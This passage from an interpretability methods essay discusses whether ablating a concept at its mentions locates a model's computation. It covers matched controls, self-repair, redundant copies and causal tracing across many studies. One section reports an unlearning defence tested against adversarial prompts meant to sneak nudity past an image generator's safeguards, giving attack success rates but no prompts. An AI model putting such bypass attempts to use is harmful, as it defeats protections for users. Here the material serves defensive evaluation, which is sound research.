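Restricting an ablation to different parts of a prompt can roughly locate an effect, even without matched controls. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* with models that accept both speech and text. Each prompt contained a recording of somebody describing a picture, its transcript, or both, and the model had to classify the speaker as "cognitively healthy" or "cognitively impaired".

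The researchers looked for MLP neurons that were active more often for one group of speakers than the other. They zeroed the 0.5% of neurons most associated with one answer and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 random sets matched for the number of neurons in each layer. In the model Kimi-Audio, zeroing one such targeted set reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers, against 16% for the random sets.

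They then repeated the ablation at only some positions, using four sets of neurons from two models, Kimi-Audio and MiniCPM-o-4.5. Zeroing the neurons everywhere except the final token had about the same effect as zeroing them everywhere. Zeroing them at the final token alone had little effect, and none of the four sets had a significantly larger effect than random neurons. The effect was largest at the question and answer options, which come after the recording and transcript. Zeroing the neurons only there did significantly more damage than zeroing random neurons for three of the four sets. Zeroing them at the recording and transcript had smaller effects.

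Zhao and colleagues restricted each random set to the same positions as the set it was compared with, which is a good control for the choice of neurons. But they didn't match the number of positions. The effect at the final token is small partly because that is only one position, while a recording takes up many. The larger effect at the question is harder to explain by the number of positions, since a question with two short options probably has fewer tokens than a spoken description of a picture.

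The strongest effect was in the segment containing the answer options, which name cognitive impairment. The recording contains evidence of impairment but doesn't name it, so under the definition of a mention used here, the result doesn't show that the concept matters away from its mentions. The segment also includes the rest of the question and the option letters, and the experiment didn't separate their effects from those of the mentions.

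The result may well depend on the option letters. The effects remained concentrated after the recording when the question and options were paraphrased, but less so when numbers replaced the letters. The ablation also seems to have changed the model's bias more than its use of the evidence. For these four sets, adding one constant to every speaker's log-odds would account for 82–91% of the mean squared change. The neurons may therefore help the model choose an option rather than represent cognitive impairment itself.

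### Training on the concept's words alone

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the part of an image generator that reads the prompt, to permanently stop the generator from producing nudity. Their training prompts came in pairs, such as "a nude woman in a forest" and "a woman in a forest". A second network classified each token's state by which of the two prompts it came from, and the fine-tuning made this as difficult as possible.

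The main version of the method trains on every token in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers marked the words that expressed the concept and trained only on those positions, keeping all other settings the same. They tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three collections of adversarial prompts, which are designed to get the concept past a model's defences.

| Version | Average attack success | Success in the hardest collection for the restricted version |
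|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Trained on the concept's words only | 11.8% | 28.3% |
| Trained on all tokens | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that intervening only at the concept's own words is not enough, because attention spreads the concept to other tokens, where the image generator can still use it. In the example, "woman" and "forest" come after "nude", so their states can carry information about it. The remaining 28.3% in the hardest collection fits this explanation.

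By the table's figures, however, training only on the tokens that mention the concept achieved 88% of the reduction in average attack success that training on all tokens did. It also did slightly less harm to ordinary images on two standard measures of quality.

However, the training could affect positions it did not target. Fine-tuning alters weights that the model uses at every token, so training on "nude" can also change how the model processes "forest". The experiment is therefore poor evidence about which positions an ordinary ablation would need to cover. The two versions also targeted different numbers of positions, and neither used random positions. Training on an equal number of unrelated words from the same prompts would have shown how much of the 88% came from choosing the concept's words.

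### Different edits at the same tokens

Some experiments edit only the tokens related to a concept, so they don't vary the position. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, removed knowledge about 18 subjects, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two language models. Their method, EMBER, edits embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. It breaks the embeddings into shared features and subtracts the features related to the concept from the embeddings of the relevant tokens. For any one concept, it changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

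As a control, they edited the same tokens in two other ways, by replacing each embedding with an average and by adding random noise. The table gives the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept, where guessing would score 25%.

| Edit | Gemma-2-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the concept's features | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| Replace with an average | 62.8% | 69.6% |
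| Add noise | 62.2% | 76.9% |

Subtracting the concept's features removed more knowledge than either control. It also reduced accuracy on related subjects slightly more, to 86.4% in Gemma against 87.6% for both controls. The comparison is evidence that the effect is concept-specific, but it doesn't test site specificity.

Replacing an entire embedding does less damage than subtracting part of it, possibly because of how strong the subtraction is. The method can subtract more than the full amount of each feature, which the researchers found often improved the results. Subtracting that much pushes the representation past zero, as with the equal-sized perturbations discussed earlier, and may do more than remove information. The comparison with noise also depends on how much noise they added.

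Two papers from earlier sections have further controls that vary what the ablation removes rather than where it removes it. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, removing ten fixed directions for random words, instead of the ten that best reconstruct each state, left 87–97% of answers intact. Cho and colleagues added a control for how closely each latent aligns with the model's token embeddings, and their result remained significant in eight of nine combinations of layer and model.

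### The partial tests compared

None of these experiments chose its positions at random, though some randomized the replacement noise, the direction or the set of neurons. Only the first two matched the number of positions in a comparison that could have come out either way. In the table, "matched" refers to the comparison between positions unless the entry says otherwise.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Positions compared | What was matched | Result |
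|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Copying Before Suppression* | Pythia-160M | Replace the whole state with noise | Answer's mention, another name's two mentions, one other token | Number, layers and scaling of the noise | Logit difference changes by −9.1 at the answer's mention, +2.1 and −4.1 at the other name's, −4.5 at the other token (end of training) |
| Dawlah and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B-IT, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3.6-27B | Remove ten word directions | Noun, last token of the sentence | Number and layer | Accuracy falls by 25, 15 and 2 points at the noun, and not at all at the end of the sentence |
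| Pola and Balasubramanian | Three Llama models | Copy states from another prompt | Keyword, earlier content tokens, final token | Length, for the content tokens | Keyword changes answers in early layers; content tokens never do, but could not have |
| Tigges and colleagues, ablation | Pythia-2.8b | Remove the sentiment direction | All tokens, commas only | Direction, not number | Logit difference falls by 71% and 18% |
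| Tigges and colleagues, patching | Pythia-2.8b | Replace the values that attention copies | Phrases, commas | Attention weights, not number | Logit difference falls by 38% and 37% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Zero selected neurons | Recording, transcript, question and options, final token | Neurons per layer in the random sets, not number of positions | Largest effect at the question and options, little at the final token |
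| Farashah and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Fine-tune the text encoder | Concept's words, all tokens | Training settings, not number | Attacks succeed 11.8% and 1.1% of the time |
| Suslik and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Edit token embeddings | The same tokens throughout | Tokens, across the different edits | Concept edit leaves accuracy at 46–49%, the controls at 62–77% |

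## Does a site-specific result locate the computation?

The two closest partial tests found the most damage at tokens that named what the answer depended on, such as "Mary". It is natural to conclude that the model works with a concept at its mentions. The argument for this has three parts:

1. Removing the violin direction at the violin's mentions lowers the log-probability of "bow" more than removing it at matched positions.
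2. Therefore, the mentions carry something that the answer needs.
3. Therefore, the model computes with the violin concept at the mentions.

With good controls, the step from 1 to 2 is fairly safe, but the step from 2 to 3 is not, because a position can supply information that the model uses at another position. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Replacing the embedding of "Nobel" breaks the completion, so that embedding is necessary, but the model combines the two words only at the position of "Peace".

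The weekday questions are a real case, since Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does the addition at the last position, not at "Monday".

### Early ablation is close to deleting the word

The most serious objection to the argument is that a site-specific result in the first few layers is almost certain in advance. Before the first layer, only positions 2 and 18 contain any information about the violin. If the violin direction captures most of what distinguishes "violin" from other nouns, removing it there is much like changing the word to "object", which would make any model that can answer the question do worse. Removing the direction at random tokens at that stage removes no information about the violin.

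The result would therefore follow from the text, regardless of how the model processes it. A model that copied everything to the last position in layer 2 would show the same early effect as one that did all its computation at the tokens that mention the concept.

The damage from changing the word itself is therefore the baseline that a site-specific result must exceed. To measure it, the researcher replaces both mentions of "violin" with "object", runs the intact model on the new prompt, and records the loss, W. Replacing the word is better than deleting it, because deletion shifts every later token and leaves a broken sentence. Averaging over several neutral words with the same number of tokens as "violin" is better than using one, since any single word could add its own information.

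The ratio E(V)/W is then the fraction of the word's contribution that an ablation removes at a given layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) similarly divide the probability regained when a state is restored by the probability lost when noise corrupts the subject's name.

In a made-up example, W is 2.8 nats in a 32-layer model. An ablation at layer 1 with an effect of 2.6 nats, or 93% of W, shows only that the answer depends on the word "violin", which the researcher could have learned by editing the prompt. An ablation at layer 14 with an effect of 1.2 nats, or 43% of W, is more informative despite its smaller effect. It shows that the answer still depends on what remains at the mentions after 14 layers in which attention could have copied the concept elsewhere, which editing the prompt could not have shown.

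The baseline also helps diagnose the ablation. A loss well above W suggests the ablation does harm beyond removing the word, perhaps by producing states that don't normally occur in the model. A loss far below W at layer 1 suggests the direction misses much of what the word contributes.

### Entry point, store or workplace

A mention can have three roles:

- An **entry point** is where the information starts. Attention copies it elsewhere in early layers, after which the state at the mention no longer matters.
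- A **store** keeps the information until later layers read it.
- A **workplace** is where the model derives new attributes from the concept, such as the fact that violinists use a bow.

The roles overlap because every mention is an entry point, and a workplace also has to store its results until another position reads them. The following tests, all applied in the middle layers, can distinguish the roles.

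| Test in the middle layers | Entry point only | Store | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the concept at the mentions | Little damage | Damage | Damage, unless the new attributes no longer depend on the direction |
| Block later positions from attending to the mentions | Little damage | Damage | Damage |
| Replace MLP outputs at the mentions | Little damage | Little damage | Damage |
| Patch the mention's state, without the concept direction, into another prompt | Little effect | Little effect | The new attribute appears |

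Patching the whole state at "violin" into a prompt about an "object" could produce "bow" for two reasons. The state may already contain the attribute, or it may contain only the violin's identity, from which the model computes the attribute at the last position. Removing the violin direction before patching makes the second explanation less likely, though other information identifying the violin could remain.

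#### Layer sweeps and frozen states

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, ran a layer sweep with questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" They replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came before roughly the top third of the layers, and "Rome" if it came later. The models therefore still relied on the state at the country's name in the middle layers. This kind of sweep cannot distinguish computing at that position from storing information there for other positions to read, because both would make the position important in those layers.

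Another of their experiments comes closer to locating the computation. They froze the states of all earlier tokens at a chosen layer, so that every later layer received the same copies. Attention could still read those states, but the model could not update them further. On 194 questions about capitals, freezing did little harm from about layer 15 of 32 onward. Replacing the same states with random vectors became harmless only at about layers 20 to 25.

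Between those points, the answer seems to have needed the information stored at the earlier tokens, but no further processing of those tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe two phases, one that gathers information and one that processes it. They froze the whole question at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the country's name. Freezing only the mentions would be a good addition to the violin experiment.

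The store can last much longer in other tasks. When Llemma-7B added and subtracted single digits, freezing was harmless from about halfway, but random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of the layers. Skipping attention from any layer onwards reduced accuracy to chance. By contrast, Yan found that Llama-3-8B could finish its sums without attention after the middle layers. The models, the sums and the details of the intervention all differed, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

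#### Blocking attention

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* provides strong evidence of a store. Qwen3-8B had to repeat a name from a short prompt while the experiment blocked attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time. Blocking it in the first half of the 36 layers caused few or no failures, but blocking it in the second half caused many, especially just past the midpoint and near the end. The model therefore does much of the necessary reading late and directly from the name's own tokens. Repeating a name requires little computation, so an ablation halfway through this model could be strongly site-specific without the name's tokens being a workplace.

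The same paper shows that other tokens can matter without storing the concept. When only the last token could attend to the name, the model gave a different form of it almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong name or none. Restoring the original strength of the last token's attention to the name fixed nearly all of the wrong or missing names, so the other tokens had been helping the model find the name.

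A mention can itself guide where the model reads. In an experiment from *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first named the owner of something and then looked up that person's locker code in a list. Replacing the state at the name in layer 4 changed the code in 72 cases. Restoring the original values (the content that attention copies) in layers 20 to 27, while keeping the altered attention weights, brought back the original code in only 18 of the 72. The name mostly affected which part of the list the model read, and the code came from that part.

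A model can also store information at tokens that don't mention it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 fifty meaningless dots before it answered questions that required adding two numbers. The numbers were readable at particular dots, and transplanting the model's saved states for those dots changed the corresponding number. Transplanting the states for dots where neither number was readable had almost no effect.

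#### Replacing MLP outputs

To test whether the computation happens at the mentions, a researcher must disrupt the MLPs there while leaving the concept in place. The researcher could replace the MLP outputs at positions 2 and 18 with averages over other nouns, then restore the violin component to its original value. If a name is split into several tokens, the replacement should start after the layers that combine them. Otherwise, any damage might occur only because the model failed to recognise the name.

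Geva and colleagues showed that early MLPs add many related words to the state at a subject's last token, so a word read out there may be related to the subject without being the answer. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a transformer had to find a particular digit of a number written in a given base. A probe at the token specifying which digit to find could recover quantities that looked like intermediate steps in the calculation, but interventions showed that the model did not use them from that token to produce its output. Similarly, finding "bow" in the state at "violin" would not show that the model gets its answer from that state.

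### A study of matching brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives an especially clear example of the difference between decoding information and using it. The small transformers in the study had two layers, with one attention head per layer, and learned to continue sequences of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open.

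Sharma and colleagues trained probes to read the nesting depth of brackets and the distance between two brackets in the nested structure from the residual stream. Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing a two-dimensional subspace for distance also had no effect, while removing a random subspace of the same size lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

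They then blocked a single attention link, from the position making the prediction to the matching opening bracket. On the harder versions, accuracy for widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link.

This result is extremely site-specific, but the opening bracket's position stores information that another position reads. Sharma and colleagues confirmed this by changing an opening bracket to the wrong type and patching in clean states at the closing position. Patching before the second layer's attention recovered none of the correct predictions, and patching after it recovered all of them. They point out that full recovery is unavoidable once the clean state is back at that position. The earlier patch is more informative, because it failed when attention had not yet brought information about the opening bracket to the closing position.

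The model may still use depth and distance, even though the ablations were harmless. Attention weights depend on two vectors, a query at the position that reads and a key at the position it reads from. When Sharma and colleagues removed the decoded directions from these vectors, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 points. Removing the directions from the residual stream may have seemed to do so little because the probes read the output of the last block, and an ablation there would come too late to affect attention.

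The models are tiny, and a task with one matching token tends to produce a single decisive link. One model trained from a different random start did the matching in its first layer instead of its second. In a similar test with subjects and verbs, blocking one link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models.

### States that repair one prompt but don't transfer to another

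Parts of a model that pass easier tests can fail the test of patching into another prompt. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times.

Quirke first looked for heads whose removal harmed performance on one kind of question more than the others, and checked that their outputs contained readable information about the task. Quirke then zeroed a head everywhere and restored its output either in the prompt or in the answer. Finally, Quirke copied a head's output from a prompt that required one operation into a prompt that required another.

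The tests can give conflicting results, as they did for one head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing a set of five heads that included this one lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 nats for questions about time and by at most 0.486 nats for any other kind of question. Restoring this head's output in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it in the answer repaired only 6%. A reasonable guess is that the head causes the model to add or subtract.

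Copying the head's output from an addition question to a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition question's answer by 1.209 nats. But a control patch between two questions that required the same operation raised the corresponding score by 1.338. The head had carried something general about the source prompt, so the first result does not show that it transferred addition.

In Quirke's main comparison, the damage from ablating eight heads or sets of heads could be repaired in the prompt, but none of the eight transferred an operation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Quirke ablated heads at every position, so the result is evidence about how to interpret necessity and repair, but it doesn't directly test site specificity.

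Failed transfer doesn't prove that a state lacks the information. To check the method, Quirke inserted a vector already known to carry a task. The vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% in prompts that left the task open, but it never worked in prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task. The failed head transfers also had to overcome an explicit instruction, so they may have been too hard a test.

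The violin's state should therefore go into a prompt with a neutral word like "object", since a prompt about a piano already supports another answer. A state from "cello" would be a useful control. If it produces "bow" just as well, the transfer shows only that the violin's state carries information about bowed instruments, not that it carries anything specific to violins.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

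Researchers have often tried to confirm a location by editing the model there. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing along with ROME, an editing method that changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP. They used tracing to choose which layer's MLP to edit.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

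Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation in success.

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where a state carries information, while editing shows where a change can override it. They didn't reject tracing altogether, since it had helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. So the evidence for the position held up better than the evidence for the layer, though they note that testing the position fact by fact would be stronger.

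Wang and Veitch (2025) extended this criticism in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* In Alpaca-7B, they chose the 16 of 1,024 attention heads from which a probe could best distinguish true answers from false ones. Editing these heads with a standard steering vector made the model's answers more truthful and informative than editing random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But when they optimised the edit separately for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as the chosen one, and so did five of 24 randomly chosen single heads.

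This is another reason to check that a direction fitted at the violin's mentions also suits the control positions. However, Wang and Veitch tested what an edit can make a model do, not what the intact model relies on, so their result is a stronger objection to localisation by editing than to localisation by ablation.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) gave a more favourable reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agreed that parts with a large effect on the output are often poor places to edit, so they looked instead for the MLP layers that add a fact to the subject's representation, for example by finding where a probe for an athlete's sport suddenly became accurate. Fine-tuning only those layers produced edits that held up better on multiple-choice versions of the question and against attempts to retrain the old facts into the model. This supports the idea that the model looks up facts in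 some MLPs, but fine-tuning changes their weights for every token, so it doesn't confirm the token position where the lookup happens.

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the model and the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used causal tracing to locate the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got layers 12, 16 and 20 for three different phrasings. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing results and editing success were strongly correlated across layers in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33), a similar kind of model. Three localisation methods agreed closely in both models, so the weak correlation in Dream gives little reason to doubt the tracing.

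### What each combination of results permits

Even a large effect at the tokens that mention a concept may reflect only part of the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that models can represent and process the same information in many places. The claims below therefore concern what the model needs at those tokens and don't rule out computation elsewhere. They assume well-matched controls and apply to the prompts and layers the researcher tested.

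| Results | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Ablation is site-specific only in early layers, and the loss is close to that from replacing the word | The answer depends on the word. The mentions are an entry point. |
| Ablation is still site-specific in the middle layers | The answer still depends on the concept direction at the mentions at that depth. |
| The same, and blocking later positions from attending to the mentions also does damage | The mentions are a store that later positions read, for its content or for guidance on where to look. |
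| The same, but freezing the mentions' states or replacing their MLP outputs does little harm | The mentions are a store, and the answer doesn't need further work there after that layer. |
| Replacing MLP outputs at the mentions does damage even with the concept direction restored | The answer needs processing at the mentions, so they are probably a workplace. |
| The same, and the mention's state without the concept direction brings the new attribute into another prompt, beyond what the controls do | The model works out that attribute at the mentions, in a form that later positions can use. |
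| Ablation is site-specific, but the state does not transfer to another prompt | The mentions matter, but what their states contribute remains unknown. |
| An edit at the mentions changes the answer, with no ablation result | It is possible to control the answer from the mentions. Where the intact model computes it remains open. |

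## What does a site-general result mean?

Suppose removing the violin direction at mentions of the violin does no more damage than removing it at random pairs of tokens. Own minus random is then close to zero, whether both losses are 2.5 nats or 0.1 nats. If both are large, the ablation may be harming the model in general, or the answer may depend on something from nearly every position. If both are small, the model may have spare copies of the concept or repair the damage later, the direction may be wrong, the readout may miss the effect, or the question may be answerable without the concept. It is therefore important to report both losses as well as the difference between them.

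### When any two positions do great damage

Large damage from random pairs is not good evidence that the concept is spread over the whole prompt, because a concept can be spread out in a way that means removing two positions does little damage. Suppose ten positions hold interchangeable copies of the violin information, and one copy is enough for the answer. Removing any two positions leaves at least eight copies, so the model still predicts "bow".

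Large effects require positions that are indispensable to the answer. If ten of the 30 control positions in the earlier worked example each held an indispensable piece of information, a random pair would include at least one of them 56% of the time. If each of those pairs caused a loss of 2.5 nats, the average loss over all pairs would be 1.4 nats. The site-general pattern in that example averaged 2.4 nats, which would require about 24 indispensable positions. Some tasks do depend on that many positions, such as adding up a long list of numbers. This is hard to believe for a violin mentioned by two words, because the 24 positions would have to include articles and punctuation marks.

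Generic damage is usually the better explanation for a site-general result. For example, the direction might overlap with a component that nearly every state contains, so removing the direction changes every state a lot. Measuring the dose at the control positions would show whether this happened.

One of three more direct tests is to remove an unrelated direction at the same positions, with the same dose. The resulting loss should be similar if the original loss came from generic damage, and much smaller if it came from a real dependence on the violin.

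Another check is to ask an unrelated question. The violin prompt also says when the instruments arrived, so the researcher could end it with "The instruments arrived on" and measure the log-probability of "Monday". If removing the violin direction lowers that log-probability just as much, the damage has little to do with violins. The two questions should be about equally hard for the intact model. Dawlah and colleagues would interpret a difference only if the accuracies on their two tasks were within 0.02 of each other.

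The third test uses control positions before the first mention. In a decoder-only model, the states at these positions are the same whichever instrument comes later, so ablating them cannot remove information that came from a mention. The violin prompt has only one such position, but the researcher can add an opening sentence that doesn't hint at music, such as "It had rained all week." The controls should still exclude the start token. A large loss from ablating these positions must be generic damage. A small loss is less conclusive, because positions further from the answer may be less sensitive to any ablation.

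An effect that grows with the strength of the intervention is not good evidence against generic damage. In a steering experiment on Gemma-3-27B-IT, Dawlah and colleagues pushed the state at a person's noun along a direction for that person's role. Quadrupling the strength of the push increased its effect on the model's role assignments from 0.013 to 0.181 in log-odds. But pushing along the direction for somebody who wasn't in the sentence had effects of 0.016 and 0.216 at the same two strengths.

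Equal losses can also result from controls that overlap with the target. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compared a group of attention heads with random heads from the same layers. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so a control with the same number of heads in each layer had to overlap with it. The control shared 222 heads with the group and destroyed 90.5% of the measured effect. Pronouns that refer to the violin could cause a milder version of this problem if used as controls.

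### Redundant copies

When both losses are small, the most useful next step is to ablate more positions. Suppose ten of 32 positions, including the two mentions, hold interchangeable copies of the concept. A random set of 20 positions includes all ten copies only 0.3% of the time, compared with 20% for a set of 28 and 47% for a set of 30. The average loss would stay close to zero for most of the range and then rise steeply. If the ablation causes generic damage instead, the loss should start growing with the first few positions. If the answer doesn't depend on the direction, the loss should stay flat even when every position is ablated.

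Numerical sequences are an example of heavy redundancy. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted a growing share of the numbers. A model trained only on intact sequences still gave the right answer half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted, plausibly because many parts of a sequence reveal the same rule. Further training on corrupted sequences raised that accuracy to 90%. These experiments changed the input, not a concept direction, but they show that ablating two positions might reveal little about such a task.

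Ablating the concept everywhere except at its mentions is a quicker test than measuring the whole curve. The researcher should leave the final position intact, because the answer may have to pass through it. The losses below are invented.

| Positions ablated | Redundant copies (nats) | Every piece needed (nats) | Direction not needed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
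| Everywhere except the mentions | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

If the two sets of positions hold redundant copies, ablating one does little damage because the model can still use the other, so the separate losses add up to much less than the joint loss. If the model needs both sets to answer, ablating either one does nearly all the damage, and the separate losses add up to much more than the joint loss. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found this second pattern for attention heads in four models. The effect of the five heads that contributed most to copying repeated text, plus the effect of the rest of their group, was well over the effect of the whole group. In Pythia-2.8B, the effects of the commas and phrases that carried sentiment were almost exactly additive, which puts them between the two patterns.

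The researcher can locate the spare copies by ablating the mentions first and then each of the other positions in turn. If ablating "Ben" raises the loss by 0.1 nats in the intact model but by 1.5 nats once the violin's mentions are ablated, "Ben" probably holds a spare copy.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used this approach to find backup attention heads in GPT-2 small. It removed the main heads for a task and ranked the others by how much more they then mattered. The ranking identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When random heads were removed instead, with as much damage to the model, the AUC was only 0.426, so the backups became important because those particular heads were missing, not just because the model was damaged. The equivalent control for positions is to ablate the piano's mentions first.

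A carelessly chosen initial set weakens the test. Adding four irrelevant heads to the main set lowered the AUC to 0.74, which is a reason not to count too many doubtful tokens as mentions.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to represent whether something is alive, then repeated its search to look for backups. It found almost no compact backup in any of the models. According to the paper, however, the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

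### Self-repair

Self-repair can hide the damage even if the model has no second copy of the concept. Research on self-repair largely began with McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues' *The Hydra Effect* (2023), although an earlier paper had reported backup heads in GPT-2 small. They replaced the output of one attention layer at the final position of a factual prompt with its output from other prompts. In one example, after they replaced layer 18's output in a 7-billion-parameter model, attention layer 20 raised the logit of the answer more than it normally did. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less.

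Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablation was in the middle layers. If later layers removed 70% of every loss, a site-specific pattern of 2.5 nats at the mentions and 0.2 at random pairs would shrink to 0.75 and 0.06. The difference would be easier to miss, but the ratio would not change, so it helps to report both.

Repair also varies between prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found repair in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, but on some prompts it more than made up for the original loss, which is another reason to test many prompts.

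The size of the model may matter too. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John. They zeroed attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the prompt, and split the result as follows:

output harm = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − change in normalisation

Suppression comes from heads that normally lower the correct name's logit, so the answer recovers when they lower it less. The backup response is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and MLPs. Normalisation rescales the state before the model computes its logits. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also held the responding heads at their normal outputs to measure how much damage those heads had been offsetting.

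| Change in logit difference | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Harm when the model can respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Harm with backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Harm with backup and suppression heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

After the ablation, the smaller model was slightly more confident in the right name than before. A null result from a model of that size is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part was unimportant, while a null result from the 12-billion-parameter model is somewhat stronger evidence. The study covered one task. Because it ablated heads at every position, it doesn't show whether repair would equalise the losses at different positions.

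Holding later heads fixed is harder in the violin experiment because some heads copy the violin information from position 18 to position 28, and holding them at their normal outputs would restore the concept. The researcher should hold only the heads whose support for "bow" rises after the ablation, and check that those heads don't read from the ablated positions.

Repair need not involve any special response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that parts of the intact model already oppose one another, and that an ablation merely releases this opposition. They had four models judge statements true or false, and gradually changed the signal in the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. For a later direction r, the contribution to the verdict was roughly

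E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it indicates the opposite answer. A negative γ_r means that r counteracts the signal, so r's contribution to the right verdict rises as the signal weakens. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well.

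How repair scales with the lost signal affects comparisons between positions. If repair is proportional to the loss, it shrinks large and small losses but leaves their ratio roughly the same. If it starts only after a large loss, it could reduce the damage at the mentions and not at the controls, making a site-specific effect look site-general. The linear relationship favours the first possibility, but it comes from one task and holds only within the range of values that occur naturally. Ablating the violin component one part at a time would show which possibility better describes a given experiment.

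Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in undamaged models from five of seven families, each layer's output partly reversed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. Ablating a single layer might therefore do little damage at any position, because it removes something the next layer would have cancelled anyway. Reversals were also more frequent at punctuation and numbers than at many ordinary words, which is another reason to match token class.

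Blocking attention has the repair problem too. Attention weights add up to one, so weakening the link to one mention leaves more weight for the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair between attention scores in five small models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families.

### When the experiment cannot show an effect

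If removing the direction at every position still has little effect, the researcher should compare the result with W, the loss from replacing the word "violin" with a neutral noun. A large W shows that the answer depends on the word, so the direction probably doesn't capture what the model uses, or the model compensates for the removal. A small W suggests that the readout is insensitive or that the question can be answered without the concept.

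Accuracy can be too insensitive to show an effect, as on Huang's arithmetic task, and averaging over several outputs can also hide one. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the missing values in new rows. They gave it data from the formula y = ab + c and corrupted one of the inputs. They then restored the activation of one token at a time to its value from the uncorrupted run.

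With one new row, the sequence had 265 tokens. Restoring the token for the missing value brought back the whole prediction, and restoring any other token had little or no effect. With 64 new rows, the sequence had 328 tokens, and none of them brought the prediction back. The researchers conclude that the computation has no single location in the sequence when the output is an average over many rows.

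The change in readout could explain this result without any change in where the model computes. Each new row added one token, which may mainly affect the prediction for its own row. Restoring that token would then recover about 1/64 of the change in the average, or 1.6%. The difference between the normal and corrupted averages was also small, so there was little to recover. Although TabPFN isn't a language model, and restoring a state tests sufficiency rather than necessity, averaging the violin question with 63 unrelated questions would similarly shrink a loss of 2.5 nats to 0.04.

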